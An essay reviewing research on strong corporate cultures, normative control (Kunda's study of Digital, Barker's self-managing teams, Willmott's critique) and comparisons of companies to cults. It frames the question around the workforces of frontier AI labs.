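# Strong corporate cultures, "corporate cults" and frontier AI labs

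## What researchers mean by a strong company culture

An organization's culture consists of the values and norms its members share, meaning what they treat as important and how they expect one another to behave. A culture is strong when most members agree on its norms and care about them enough to enforce them. Systematic research on organizational culture was rare until the 1980s, according to the National Academies' *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997). Scholars have disagreed ever since about whether a strong culture is desirable or worrying.

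The disagreement now extends to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. OpenAI, for example, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. People who believe their work is that important have an unusually good reason to work together, and perhaps also to keep their doubts to themselves. Some critics call such companies cult-like. That charge is hard to judge without first defining a strong culture, since many ordinary companies have one.

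### Values, norms and rules

In *Organizational Culture*, Schein (1990) found little agreement among researchers on what "culture" meant or how to measure it. He thought popular usage had added to the confusion by applying the word to everything from common habits to the values that senior managers hoped to instil. Howard-Grenville, Bertels and Boren (2023) distinguish three meanings of culture, which they regard as complementary: shared values, the mental frames through which people see the world, and a repertoire of actions that people use in patterned ways. Research on strong cultures mostly uses the first.

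*Leading by Leveraging Culture* (Chatman and Cha, 2003) describes culture in terms of values, which define what is important, and norms, which define which attitudes and behaviors are appropriate. Managers enforce rules, which are formal directives, while colleagues enforce norms, which don't have to be written down.

Their illustration comes from the department store Nordstrom, where Chatman was shopping for shoes. The salesman, Lance, did not have the pair she wanted, so a second salesman, Howard, called around, found them at a competitor, Macy's, and had them mailed to her home, with Nordstrom paying for delivery. On her way out, she overheard Howard telling Lance that he had let the others down. Howard was not Lance's boss, and no rule required either man to call a rival store. Nordstrom's guidance to new staff was essentially to use good judgment. This is one customer's anecdote, but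 it shows the kind of behavior researchers look for as evidence of a norm, in which one employee corrects another, unprompted, for falling short of a standard they both recognize.

Norms do not always serve the employer. In Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson's classic study of Western Electric's Hawthorne Plant, workers agreed among themselves how much each person should produce and shunned those who produced too much or too little. Few workers deviated, and according to Chatman and Cha, the group's expectations influenced them more than money or the physical workplace did.

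In *Birds of a Feather*, Van den Steen and Li (2020) propose that a culture's shared beliefs and preferences give rise to social norms, which people may then enforce even against their own beliefs and preferences. If that is right, visible agreement in a company is weak evidence of what its employees think.

### Consensus, intensity and content

Much of this research uses a definition from two business-school professors, Charles O'Reilly and Jennifer Chatman, who define a strong culture as a set of norms and values that are widely shared and strongly held across an organization. They developed it in a 1996 article subtitled "Corporations, Cults, and Commitment", so the comparison with cults long predates the AI labs. In *Paradigm lost*, Chatman and O'Reilly (2016) argued that the field had stagnated because it lacked a precise concept of culture, and they restated their own. They argued that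 such norms work as a system of social control.

"Widely shared" and "strongly held" are two separate measurements, and Chatman, Caldwell and colleagues (2014), in *Parsing organizational culture*, pull them apart:

- Culture consensus is the degree to which members agree about a broad set of norms.
- Norm intensity is the force with which members hold one specific norm.
- Norm content is what the norm actually says.

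A culture is strong when both consensus and intensity are high. Researchers need to measure consensus across many norms, because asking about only one or two may lead them to badly misjudge how much people agree. Intensity is how strongly people feel about a norm, and it shows when members predictably and consistently tell each other when they fall short. A typical strong-culture firm has only one or two norms that people feel this strongly about. Strength doesn't depend on the content of the norms, so a company that is intense about cooperation can have as strong a culture as one that is intense about speed or about checking every figure twice.

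A culture can have high intensity without high consensus, or the reverse. Where intensity is high and consensus low, Chatman and colleagues speak of "warring factions". For example, manufacturing and accounting may prize attention to detail while research and strategic planning do not value it. Chatman and Cha saw this in many high-technology firms, where marketers wanted features that customers had asked for, engineers wanted elegant designs, and both groups cared a great deal. Where consensus is high and intensity low, the culture is "vacuous". Its members know what top management values but neither strongly approve nor strongly disapprove of it. They will not stay late or take risks for the stated values, or rebuke a colleague who ignores them. Chatman and Cha think vacuous cultures are more common than warring factions, and attribute this to companies that took up culture as a fad and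 only professed to care about it.

A company's published values are therefore almost useless as evidence of a strong culture, even if every employee can recite them. The evidence that matters is what happens to someone who breaks them.

Studies of "strong culture" measure different things, which makes their results hard to compare. Organizational psychologists have usually surveyed members about one norm, such as safety or customer service, and counted the culture as strong if the answers varied little. John Kotter and James Heskett, in a study of 207 large firms, instead asked outsiders to judge whether managers commonly spoke of their company's style, whether the firm had made its values known through a creed and tried to get managers to follow it, and whether it ran on long-standing policies rather than those of the current chief executive. As the sociologist Jesper Sørensen pointed out,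 none of these questions directly measures whether employees agree with one another. A firm with a well-known creed could score high even if its employees cared little about it.

### Intel's norm of disagreement

People in a company with a strong culture can still think differently from one another, as seems to be the case at the chipmaker Intel. Charlan Nemeth and Barry Staw came close to arguing otherwise in 1989, when they warned that strong norms push people to adopt the dominant view, or at least to affirm it in front of their peers.

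Andy Grove, who led Intel for many years, promoted a practice called "constructive confrontation". In a 1996 book he described it as "ferocious arguing and disagreement about ideas in the pursuit of new knowledge". Selling Power's *How to Make Confrontation Work for You* (2010) gives an Intel insider's explanation that problems are inevitable and lead to conflicts. If a company loses an order, for example, the sales force and the quality-control people will probably disagree about whether the salesperson slipped up or the product got worse. According to this account, coworkers in most companies then ignore the problem or hold on to resentment, which makes both the problem and the feelings worse, while coworkers at Intel were supposed to argue it out.

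Chatman and colleagues say that Intel had a strong culture even though people voiced many different opinions in its meetings. Employees agreed about the culture and felt intensely about its norm of disagreeing and challenging current practice, so an engineer who attacked a colleague's plan was conforming. Whether conformity to a norm makes people behave alike depends on the content of the norm. People who all follow a norm of experimenting, for example, can end up doing quite different things.

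Constructive confrontation seems to me to answer Nemeth and Staw's worry only where the norm protects the dissenter, and the evidence that it did so at Intel is thinner. Grove's book records what the chief executive wanted. The Conference Board's *Resentment, Jealousy, Feuds* carries a journalist's recollection of Intel as "a pressure cooker, full of shouters and table-pounders", a company he resolved to keep at a distance. A norm of loud argument can silence people who do not like to shout. Bentley's *How Intel's 'Constructive Confrontation' Can Still Work in the 21st Century Workplace* (2017) reports that Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, said the method no longer worked as it had under Grove. Krzanich did not want fists on the table, and thought it simpler to let people speak their minds because the company needed everyone's ideas.

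The norm also had limits. Grove did not expect arguing to produce unanimity, and he calls that hope naive in a passage that Roberto (2016) quotes in *Andy Grove*. But he did expect people who lost an argument to commit fully to the decision. The arguments he had in mind were about ideas and knowledge. An engineer could criticize chip designs every week without ever asking whether Intel should be making chips. A company can debate its methods fiercely while agreeing almost completely on its purpose, and a visitor who sees only the debate will overestimate how much dissent there is.

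### Force, pay and shared belief

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni's *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations* (1961) supplied the standard framework for explaining why a company would want a strong culture when it already pays people to do what it asks. It classifies organizations by which of three kinds of power they use to get their lower-ranking members to comply. Coercive power rests on physical sanctions, such as pain or confinement, or the threat of them. Remunerative power rests on wages and other material rewards. Normative power rests on symbolic rewards, such as esteem, prestige, ritual and acceptance by others. Etzioni remarks that "persuasive" or "manipulative" would be a more eloquent name for normative power, but that he avoided such words because they sound bad.

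Each kind of power tends to go with a way of feeling about the organization. Prisoners are alienated, meaning intensely negative. People who work for the money are calculative, meaning mildly positive or mildly negative and attentive to the bargain. Parishioners and devoted party members have a strong positive commitment, which Etzioni calls moral involvement. Of the nine possible combinations of power and involvement, he expected the three matched pairs to be the most common because they work best. Appeals to ideals are wasted on people who feel alienated, and force would destroy the morale of the committed. Textbooks still use the scheme. OpenStax's *Power in Interpersonal Relations* gives a prison as the typical coercive organization and a business as an essentially "utilitarian" one, held together by pay.

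A strong culture, then, is normative power inside an organization that also relies on wages. Etzioni thought that two kinds of power tend to neutralize each other when an organization emphasizes both over the same people. He cited the sociologist Robert Merton's study of an American war-bond drive that appealed only to patriotism and left out sound investment. Merton asked 978 people whether it was a good idea to give things to those who bought bonds. Half were opposed in principle, and many of the rest thought it a good idea only for other people. But Etzioni also noted that a church has more power over its priest, whom it both pays and inspires, than over an ordinary parishioner, and that some organizations make heavy use of two kinds of power by keeping them apart. He thought most organizations rely mainly on one kind of power, and neutralization seemed to him the major reason, but he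 conceded that nobody had yet established how far this tendency to specialize goes or explained it satisfactorily.

He also distinguishes normative power that leaders exercise over subordinates, by handing out prestige and performing rituals, from the power equals have over each other, by granting or withholding acceptance. Power among equals is useful to management only if management can steer it. Howard's rebuke to Lance and the shunning at Hawthorne were both examples of this power, but the first worked for Nordstrom and the second worked against Western Electric.

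### Admirers and critics

Managers were the first big audience for the idea. In 1982 Tom Peters and Robert Waterman published *In Search of Excellence*, and Terrence Deal and Allan Kennedy published *Corporate Cultures*, which emphasized company heroes, rites and rituals. Both books argued that managers could shape a culture and that doing so would improve performance. This message was welcome at the time. Fortune's *The Corporate Culture Vultures* describes companies under pressure from recession, deregulation and foreign competition, and a "fashionable view" that the wrong culture kept them from adapting. Its example was AT&T, where managers' strong values and norms got in the way of serving different customers differently.

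The research behind the most famous of these books, *In Search of Excellence*, was loose. According to Quartz's summary, the consultancy McKinsey sent Peters around the United States in 1977, and he talked to people from 46 companies with, in his own words, no carefully designed work plan and no theory to prove. Interviews at admired companies can show what those companies have in common, but not that less successful companies lack it.

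Peters and Waterman also promised that, within a framework of shared values, employees would know what the company expected of them and have room to act on their own initiative. Chatman and Cha, who write as consultants as well as researchers, make a similar claim. They say that the less formal direction employees get, the more ownership they take of their work, and that managers can stop supervising them so closely.

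The British management scholar Hugh Willmott argued in 1993 that this arrangement is a form of control, and *Renewing Strength* (Willmott, 2003) restates and defends that argument. Management chooses the values, or at least approves them. Employees can decide how to serve those values but have no say in whether they are the right ones, and this is called autonomy in the books. Willmott compares it to the "newspeak" of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which words come to mean their opposites. Following Max Weber, he argues that real autonomy requires a person to weigh rival values and choose among them, which requires a workplace where people can air those values. Strong cultures exclude rival values and the people who hold them. Peters and Waterman openly acknowledged that people who don't fit must leave, writing that "you either buy into their norms or you get out".

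A defender could reply that employees are free to leave, and that many chose the company because they already shared its values. I think the first point is weaker, since Willmott is criticizing what the firm does to people who stay. But he concedes that attempts to "strengthen" a culture, though dangerous, frequently fail. Employees bring other loyalties to work, and often respond with resistance or with cynical, calculating compliance instead of commitment.

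*A holistic view on the opportunities and threats of normative control* (Colling and Ceulemans, 2023) reviewed 79 articles on normative control, the practice of directing work by shaping what employees think, feel and believe. It found that optimists about the practice dominated in the 1980s and critics in the 1990s, when Gideon Kunda's ethnography of an engineering company became a central text. In the 2000s, skeptics doubted that managers could change employees so easily. In the 2010s, a new set of critics turned to companies that invite people to "be themselves" at work and profit from the result. Some optimists remained throughout, and some have since argued that shared values help with innovation. Of the 79 articles, 27 deal with negative attitudes among employees, 26 with ethical concerns and 22 with engagement. Much of the early work on both sides was conceptual, and quantitative studies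 remained scarce until the 2010s, so the older arguments are much more confident than their data justify.

Placing the optimists first and the critics second may be a little misleading. Anteby and Rajunov (2023), in *The Darker Side of Strong Organizational Cultures*, trace research on organizational culture back to moral questions about ideological control, which a later interest in performance gradually displaced. They are most troubled by the case in which managers mean well and employees come to see the culture as good for them, but it still harms the workers, the firm or society.

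## Normative control: managing employees through their beliefs

Critics of strong cultures draw much of their evidence from one book, *Engineering Culture* (Kunda, 2006), which first appeared in 1992. Gideon Kunda studied the engineering division of a large American high-tech company that he called "Tech". Building on Etzioni's idea of normative power, he defined normative control as the attempt to draw out and direct the effort a company needs by "controlling the underlying experiences, thoughts and feelings that guide their actions" (quoted in *Cultural control and the "culture manager"*, Grugulis, Dundon and Wilkinson, 2000). Under this kind of control, employees work hard because they identify with the company's goals and enjoy the work, and they become morally attached to the company in exchange for symbolic rewards.

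Normative control is defined as an attempt, so a company can practise it on employees who never come to believe what it wants them to. Researchers disagree far more about whether it works than about whether managers try it.

### Supervision, pay and learning the job

Richard Edwards, who wrote a standard history of workplace control, described three older ways of getting people to do the desired work. In a small firm, the owner knows everyone, and many workers feel a personal loyalty they are reluctant to break. Edwards thought this loyalty was bound to fade once a company grew too large for daily contact with its owner. Larger firms rely on machinery that sets the pace, or on hierarchy and written rules.

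Normative control can look like an attempt to create that loyalty on a larger scale. Grugulis and colleagues studied "ConsultancyCo", a British software consultancy that had grown from twelve friends to about 150 people. Its founder appointed a "culture manager" and gave her £250,000 for one year's weekends away, pub nights, charity events and fancy-dress parties. These took place in employees' own time and were voluntary only in name. At work, though, employees had considerable freedom. Grugulis and colleagues argue that normative control seems liberating because the company does not regulate employees' tasks, even when it regulates much else.

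An employee who works for the money can dislike the company and still do the job, whereas under normative control the dislike is itself a problem for the manager. In practice, companies combine these methods. At ConsultancyCo, recruitment, pay and interesting work did at least as much as the costume parties to hold the company together, so the parties alone don't explain everyone's enthusiasm.

Normative control is harder to distinguish from ordinary socialization, since every job teaches newcomers how people there behave. A nurse learns strong norms in her first year on a ward, but many of them come from her profession, and she can cite them against the hospital. Under normative control, the employer designs the lessons to shape how employees feel about it, and rewards those who visibly embrace them.

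### Kunda's year at Tech

Kunda began the research as a doctoral student at MIT's Sloan School of Management, where John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein advised his thesis, *Engineering culture* (Kunda, 1987). With the company's permission, he spent about a year in the field in the mid-1980s, watching meetings and everyday work, interviewing employees and collecting internal documents. He never named the company, but other researchers widely identify it as Digital Equipment Corporation, a Massachusetts minicomputer maker.

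According to a 1995 summary of *Engineering Culture*, popular management books praised Tech's culture for driving employees to peak performance and self-fulfilment, while academic critics saw only tyranny in disguise. Kunda wanted to find out how employees experienced it.

The company had grown from a few hundred people to tens of thousands, and its managers did not trust the founding spirit to spread on its own, so they put it in writing. Internal publications described Tech as an informal place where good ideas came from below, where employees should do what they thought was right, and where whoever proposed something should carry it out. Talking About Organizations' *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, a podcast episode on the book, also mentions carefully staged messages from leaders and trained culture experts. One manager told Kunda that giving orders did not work at Tech, so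 managers had to work through the culture. He said that ideally people would have the religion and not know how they got it.

Kunda paid most attention to talk. He used the term "presentational rituals" for events such as speeches by senior managers, training workshops and routine team meetings. These events had practical purposes, but they also required people to act as committed members in front of one another. An engineer at a workshop, for example, showed that she belonged by arguing frankly in the approved informal style. During breaks and lulls, people dropped the role and made fun of the event, then resumed it. Anyone who kept up the mockery at the wrong moment could expect colleagues, as well as the speaker, to press him to return to the role.

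Tech directed this effort at only part of its workforce. Engineers and managers were full members of the culture, secretaries and other hourly staff were marginal, and temporary workers were outsiders, although they worked in the same buildings. Tech managed hourly and temporary workers much more through the usual tools of hours, instructions and pay. The reason is probably practical. Grugulis and colleagues point out that professional work is complex and hard to measure, so employers have always had trouble controlling it from outside. A manager can count a temporary typist's hours more easily than she can tell whether a software engineer is thinking hard enough.

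### How engineers with so much freedom came to overwork

Tech's promises of autonomy were not simply false. Engineers really could choose many of their projects and hours, and control worked through that freedom.

When nobody tells an engineer how much to do, she has to judge whether she has done enough by looking at her colleagues. They are competing for projects and recognition, and they have also heard that committed people do whatever the work requires. Because she volunteered for the project, the long evenings look like her own choice, and complaining about them would mean criticizing her own decision. The company makes demands on her time without ever giving her an order she could refuse.

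Many engineers understood this. Kunda described their habit of "cognitive distancing", in which people dispute the official line and show that they know what is really going on. They joked about the slogans and the people who wrote them. In a comment printed with the 2006 edition, the sociologist Richard Scott took the book's main lesson to be that cultural pressure affects employees even when they know someone is manipulating them.

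The jokes changed how the work felt but not how long people worked. An engineer could laugh at the speech about commitment at four and still be at her desk at nine that night, because she still cared about her project, her colleagues and her reputation. Some people burned out. Colleagues could take burnout as a sign of how much someone had given, but they also expected people to set their own limits on work. They therefore thought that anyone who burned out had managed this badly, and they put little of the blame on Tech, which had never ordered anyone to stay late.

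Kunda studied one division of one company during its years of growth, with no comparison firm, so his evidence can't separate the culture's effect on overwork from the effects of ambition, absorbing technical problems and ordinary deadlines. Engineers also work late at many companies that have no staff dedicated to culture. He does show convincingly that seeing through an ideology does little to protect employees from its influence, at least when their whole job is organized around it.

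### Barker's teams

James Barker's 1993 study describes normative control without culture experts at a small electronics manufacturer he called ISE Communications. In 1988 the company replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams. Management supplied a statement of its vision, and each team decided what that meant in practice. A team might agree, for example, that its members took personal responsibility for getting orders out on time.

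The company then hired people who had not taken part in those conversations. Existing members wanted them to show the same commitment, so they turned the shared values into rules about attendance and conduct, some of them quite exact. They enforced these rules on newcomers and on each other. One worker told Barker that he used to be able to relax when the boss was away, but now the whole team was around him, watching. Barker called this concertive control, a term he took from the communication scholars Phillip Tompkins and George Cheney. He concluded that it constrained workers more tightly than the old supervisors had.

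A supervisor has many people to watch, while teammates are always present. Workers can also unite in resenting a supervisor and bending the rules, as the Hawthorne workers did. At ISE, the same group that might have protected a slow or unlucky worker enforced the rules. Tech's engineers could make fun of slogans that someone in an office had written for them, but Barker's workers would have found it awkward to laugh at slogans they had written themselves.

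The teams made their own rules, but they did not choose what the company was for or how much it had to ship, and late arrivals had no neutral person to appeal to. A defender of self-management could still argue, with some force, that people who make their own rules are governing themselves, and that having no rules about lateness would be unfair to those who arrive on time.

### Willmott's premises

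Barker and Kunda report what happened in particular companies, but Willmott's 1993 article, *Strength is Ignorance; Slavery is Freedom*, contains very little data. Its claim that strong cultures pass off conformity as autonomy therefore depends on its premises. Willmott assumes that autonomy means weighing rival values, that people can do this only where others hold and voice different values, and that culture programs drive those others out. He also argues that managers don't need to watch employees closely, because those who fall short of the official values feel anxiety, shame or guilt and discipline themselves.

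Willmott concludes that a culture program that fully succeeded would leave employees less able to judge the company's goals, however much initiative they showed in pursuing them. He distinguishes such programs from earlier theories of humane management. Writers such as Elton Mayo and Douglas McGregor thought that employers and employees already shared interests and would cooperate once managers understood their staff, whereas the culture books of the 1980s told managers to build the consensus themselves.

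Barker's teams are good evidence of that self-discipline. The argument's weakest premise is that independent thought needs colleagues who hold and voice different values. Employees can also hear rival values from their families, religions, unions and friends in other lines of work. How much a workplace with a single set of values narrows their thinking must depend on how much of their lives it takes up, which is one reason long hours matter to this argument. Willmott's idea of autonomy is also a philosophical ideal that not everyone shares. A doctor who took her values from a teacher she admired, and never seriously considered any others, may still be thinking for herself when she applies them.

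### Employees who see through it

The most common objection is that Willmott and like-minded scholars take managers at their word. *Down with Big Brother!* (Fleming, 2013) reports Paul Thompson and Stephen Ackroyd's complaint that such studies overestimated what culture programs achieve and underestimated workers' ability to frustrate them. Ackroyd and Thompson also objected that a focus on identity and values obscures ordinary grievances, such as hours, benefits and unfair treatment.

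Fleming partly defends Willmott here. He finds people who refuse to buy in on almost every page of Willmott's article, silenced or expelled but always expected. Willmott distrusts cynicism, the most common form of refusal. He thought that employees who felt they saw through the culture could find it easier to go along with it. In Fleming's paraphrase, the cynic moves from playing along without believing to playing along *because* she does not believe. A company that tolerates cynics can point to them as proof of its openness. Citing Kunda's study, Willmott added that cynicism at Tech became so general that employees questioned every belief equally, and so had no standpoint from which to refuse anything.

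Fleming and Spicer (2003), in *Working at a Cynical Distance*, set out three competing views of employee cynicism. Pro-management writers treat it as a psychological defect to correct. Humanist critics see it as a way for workers to protect a private self from the company. The third view, close to Willmott's, is that cynicism helps the control work, because people who feel inwardly free keep doing the job. Others have called it a safety valve.

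Fleming doubts the third view, asking how refusing all beliefs can erode a person's ability to refuse. One possible answer is that people can refuse to believe and still comply. Someone who thinks every value is a sham has no particular reason to lose a promotion over any one of them. But Fleming's other point, that cynicism need not stay private, is stronger. Employees can joke publicly at the boss's expense, or use the company's own words in ways that managers cannot easily disown.

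*The labour of dis-identification* (Fleming, 2006) collects examples of employees using a company's culture against it. Employees who hear a great deal about trust and self-management can point out that nobody trusts them or lets them manage anything. They can also follow the culture too well, as a kind of work-to-rule, by filling the suggestion box with half-useful suggestions or covering a car in company stickers. The paper draws on eight months of interviews at an Australian call center with about a thousand staff, but it illustrates its argument with only four of the interviews. Fleming questions the idea that cynicism protects a private self. In his view, people partly become who they are by repeatedly setting themselves against the company. If so, a culture program can produce opposition that was not there before.

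*In the end, you can only slag people off for so long*, a study of work blogs and interviews with their writers, suggests that cynicism about the company can also give employees a sense of control and attach them more closely to their occupation. A programmer who despises her firm's slogans may care intensely about what other programmers think of her code, which can help or hurt the firm depending on the code she writes.

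None of these works gives a test for when cynicism counts as resistance, but it seems fairly clear that resistance would show up in what people do, such as going home earlier, turning down projects or objecting where a manager can hear. By Kunda's account, employees at Tech joked but still overworked, which favors the safety-valve view for that company. This is weak evidence about call centers, where the work is dull and employees have less reason to care about it.

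### The employee who already agreed

Suppose a chemist has wanted for years to make cheaper batteries. She joins a company with that mission, works sixty hours a week, and sincerely says she would not want to work anywhere else. Is the company controlling her?

On Kunda's definition, the answer depends on what the company does. The managers did not give her the belief, so merely employing her does not amount to control. Willmott came to accept something similar, allowing in a 2003 essay that workers may actively support their employer's values without suffering from "false consciousness", the Marxist term for failing to see one's real interests. If critics deny this, and take belief as evidence that control has worked and cynicism as evidence that it has worked more subtly, then no employee's attitude could count against their claim.

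Her prior agreement doesn't settle the question, because it covers much less than the company may later ask of her. Wanting cheaper batteries does not commit anyone to working every weekend, trusting the chief executive's judgment, or keeping quiet about a fire in the test lab. Normative control could begin when managers treat these as things anyone who cared about batteries would obviously accept. She is especially exposed because the appeal is to something she does believe, and she may find it harder to laugh at than Tech's engineers found the company's slogans.

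A company that hires only people who already believe, as some critics say AI labs do, can have a workforce in near-total agreement without changing anybody's mind. Its employees joined freely, but the workplace is still the kind Willmott worried about, where nobody thinks differently. It can be hard to tell from outside how such agreement came about. In the ConsultancyCo survey, 89% of respondents said they were fully committed to the company and 95% said their colleagues were. Most respondents had joined only a year or two earlier, and the survey results don't establish whether the company had made them enthusiastic, had picked enthusiastic people, or had taught them what to put on a survey.

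We can learn whether the chemist's agreement is her own by seeing how the company responds when she changes her mind. It probably is if she can say that the mission is going wrong, or leave at five for a month, and still have her colleagues' respect and her next promotion. But if the company reliably treats doubts about its methods as doubts about batteries, it is using her conviction to manage her, even though the conviction was hers to begin with.

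### What became of Digital

Digital was among the largest computer companies in the world when Kunda was there, and its long tradition of avoiding layoffs gave employees a reason beyond slogans to treat it as more than an employer. Losses ended that tradition, and Digital cut tens of thousands of jobs in the early 1990s. Its co-founder Ken Olsen, who had run the company for 35 years, left under pressure from the board in 1992. Compaq bought what remained in 1998 for about $9.6 billion and merged into Hewlett-Packard four years later.

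The exchange Kunda described, of symbolic rewards for moral attachment, turned out to bind employees much more than the company. An employee who had given Digital her evenings because it felt like a family had no claim on it in return. In a new conclusion to the 2006 edition, Kunda reviewed the company's decline and reconsidered his arguments. Schein, who had also consulted for Olsen for many years, published his own account, *DEC Is Dead, Long Live DEC*, in 2003. He argued that the culture had outlived the company because former employees took its habits to their next jobs.

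## Cult-like culture and the claim that it is a business advantage

In *Built to Last* (1994), Jim Collins and Jerry Porras of Stanford's business school studied companies that had prospered for generations. Kunda had treated the religion at Tech as a problem for its engineers, but Collins and Porras treated something similar as a reason why some companies outlast their rivals, and they advised managers to build a "cult-like culture". Other scholars have compared companies to cults, some neutrally and some as an accusation, and they don't all have the same features in mind.

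### Four accounts of the resemblance

Collins and Porras found that the admired companies they studied shared four features with cults. Employees held an ideology fervently. The company indoctrinated them in it through orientation courses, company history and a private vocabulary. It insisted on a tight fit, so people who didn't suit the place soon left. And it encouraged elitism, the feeling of belonging to something special.

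*Building Companies to Last* (Collins, 1995) describes how Disneyland calls its employees "cast members" and its customers "guests", and how every newcomer takes a course called Disney Traditions to learn that the company's business is to make people happy. At Granite Rock, a Californian supplier of rock and asphalt, anyone who rejects the ideology of quality, service and fairness does not belong, however much business they bring in. The list of features does not include a revered leader, and Collins was wary of such leaders. He compared a charismatic visionary to someone who can tell the time by looking at the sun, and thought it better to build a clock, which keeps working after its maker dies.

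Charles O'Reilly had made the comparison earlier and more neutrally, in a 1989 article arguing that cults, religious groups and strong-culture companies build commitment with a few common techniques. Members take part in small steps, each of which commits them a little further. Managers use symbols to help people interpret why they are working. Colleagues give consistent cues about what matters, and the organization rewards people with recognition and approval. A university choir also uses these techniques. O'Reilly and Chatman developed the comparison in their 1996 article. According to an LSE blog post, they concluded that the same social control can improve coordination and performance or exploit people and lead to harm.

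O'Reilly did see a difference, according to Wheeler's *Separating Religion from Cult* (2020). He thought that members of cults and religious organizations internalize the group's values, whereas employees of a strong-culture company identify with the company because it stands for something they value. This distinction is hard to apply to someone like the battery chemist, who held the company's values before she had heard of it.

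*Transformational Leadership, Corporate Cultism, and the Spirituality Paradigm* (Tourish and Pinnington, 2002) criticizes transformational leadership by comparing it to cults. In this popular theory, a good leader changes what followers want, while an ordinary manager bargains with them. The paper divides the theory into five components (charismatic leadership, a compelling vision, intellectual stimulation, individual consideration and a common culture) and matches each with a counterpart in cults. In a cult, for example, the vision comes only from the top, and members must agree with it to belong. The counterpart of individual consideration, the attention a good boss pays to each employee, is "love bombing", in which members shower a recruit with affection to win him over.

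The resemblance is weaker than the matching headings suggest, since most decent managers show some consideration for their staff. The alarming items are all in the cult column, such as punished dissent, a leader who is the only source of important ideas, and a group that monopolizes its members' time. A manager could practise transformational leadership without any of them. Tourish and Pinnington partly concede this, saying that adopting the theory no more makes a company a cult than one episode of drunkenness makes someone an alcoholic. They see cultishness as a continuum and argue that the theory moves companies further along it than is desirable. They base this on a review of earlier research, not on measurements of companies before and after a transformational leader arrived.

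Many cult researchers start from the work of Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist who interviewed people who had been through "thought reform" in Communist China and published his findings in 1961. He listed eight marks of what he called ideological totalism. A totalist group controls all communication, stages events so that they seem to have a higher purpose, demands purity, extracts confessions, treats its doctrine as a sacred science, speaks in loaded jargon, puts doctrine above a person's own experience, and claims to decide who has a right to exist.

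Graamans (2024), who had first-hand experience of both corporate and cultic environments, compared the two on Lifton's eight criteria and found them similar on all eight. The fundamental difference he found is that a company cannot control its employees' whole environment, at least for now, and he suspects that this is why so many culture programs fail. That difference is easy to check, since most employees go home after work, but one person's recollections can't show how common the similarities are.

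| Feature | Collins and Porras | O'Reilly and Chatman | Tourish and Pinnington | Lifton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ideology | Required | Required, as shared norms and values | Required, set by the leader | Required, beyond question |
| Deliberate teaching of it | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Misfits must leave | Required | Not required | Required | Required, as purity |
| Sense of being an elite | Required | Not required | Required | Required |
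| Revered leader | Discouraged | Not required | Required | Reverence for those who speak for the doctrine |
| Punishment for doubt | Only for rejecting the ideology | Colleagues' disapproval | Required | Required |
| Control of outside contact | Not required | Not required | Not required, but the group takes up members' time | Required |

Definitions of "cult-like culture" usually start with Collins and Porras's four features, and critics add a revered leader and punishment of dissent. If a company's staff believe passionately in its creed but argue openly and don't revere their chief executive, the company is cult-like in the sense that Collins and Porras recommend, but not in the sense that worries Tourish and Pinnington.

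### What separates a cult from a demanding employer

Long hours and odd customs don't distinguish a strong culture from a cult. Collins admired Manco, a Cleveland duct tape company where people in yellow duck costumes walked the halls and top salespeople celebrated by jumping into an ice-cold pond. Clearer Thinking, which publishes an online test of how cultish a group is, reports that people seem to distinguish harmless eccentricity from behavior that restricts members' autonomy or isolates them. The test's questions account for 63% of its users' judgments, so it matches popular intuition, but that intuition could be wrong.

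Tourish and Pinnington note that most scholars who use the word "cult" criticize what such groups do more than what they believe. They quote a 1986 definition from the American Family Foundation, an organization that studied cults, which requires both excessive devotion and the use of "unethical manipulative or coercive techniques of persuasion and control" to advance the leaders' goals at members' actual or possible expense. By this definition, employees' devotion alone does not make a company a cult.

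Deception in recruiting is probably the clearest of these techniques. Surgical residents work punishing hours for years, but they know about the hours before they apply. Tourish and Pinnington list withholding crucial information as an unethical way to maintain support for a group. Love bombing is also deceptive, because recruits mistake a tactic for friendship. A company would be doing something similar if it hid its finances from people it paid in stock.

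Cults also isolate their members. According to INSEAD Knowledge, they portray families or even the government as villains, so converts come to depend on the group for their physical and emotional needs and find it very hard to leave. Few employers try to turn staff against their relatives, but a company can come to occupy most of someone's life in more pleasant ways. Wheeler cites the scholars Dave Arnott and Russell Juban, who argue that services as ordinary as dry cleaning can help turn a business into an employee's community. An employee whose friends all work at the company and whose savings are in its shares gives up much more than a salary when she resigns.

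How a group treats doubt is harder to judge from outside, because every organization sometimes tells people to stop arguing. Grove expected this at Intel once a decision was made, but an engineer could still say that the decision was wrong. In a cult, doubting the doctrine is itself the offense. Tourish, Collinson and Barker (2009) use the term "coercive persuasion" for systems of constraint that people build through talk and then find difficult to challenge. They count Barker's self-managing teams among their examples, so it seems that a group without a guru can also punish doubt severely.

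All these practices come in degrees. In *Manipulative Businesses*, Kulik and Alarcon (2016) describe "secular business cults" that follow the model of religious ones, and trace them to a combination of social conditions, business conditions and antisocial people. Wheeler quotes them as saying that nobody has clarified the gray area between a strong culture and a business cult. Still, a company that recruits honestly, lets staff keep their outside lives and leave without great loss, and tolerates doubt about its purpose is at worst a demanding employer, however fervent its staff are.

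### Why a cult-like culture might help a business

The case for an advantage rests on four premises, about selection, coordination, effort and retention.

A company that announces its ideology loudly attracts people who share it and puts off people who don't, so it needs to do less persuading. It can also remove employees who don't fit. In Stanford GSB's *Great Company Culture Is More Than Creating a Nice Place to Work*, Chatman cites General Electric and Cisco, which set high turnover rates for employees who fail to follow their strategic priorities, and calls this a strong-culture practice. The argument is plausible, but selection also excludes useful people. Granite Rock gives up good salespeople who don't share its ideology, and any company that selects for belief will hire fewer people who would notice if the belief were wrong.

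People who share beliefs can also predict what their colleagues will do, so they can act without waiting for instructions. Manco's employees had wide latitude to make decisions. Chatman and Cha caution that a company has to develop its strategy before it can shape a culture, and that the culture must serve the strategy. Coordination speeds up bad plans as well as good ones.

The premise that cult-like cultures make employees work harder has the best evidence from inside companies. Engineers at Digital ("Tech") worked late without being told to, but they also burned out, and their long hours did not save the company.

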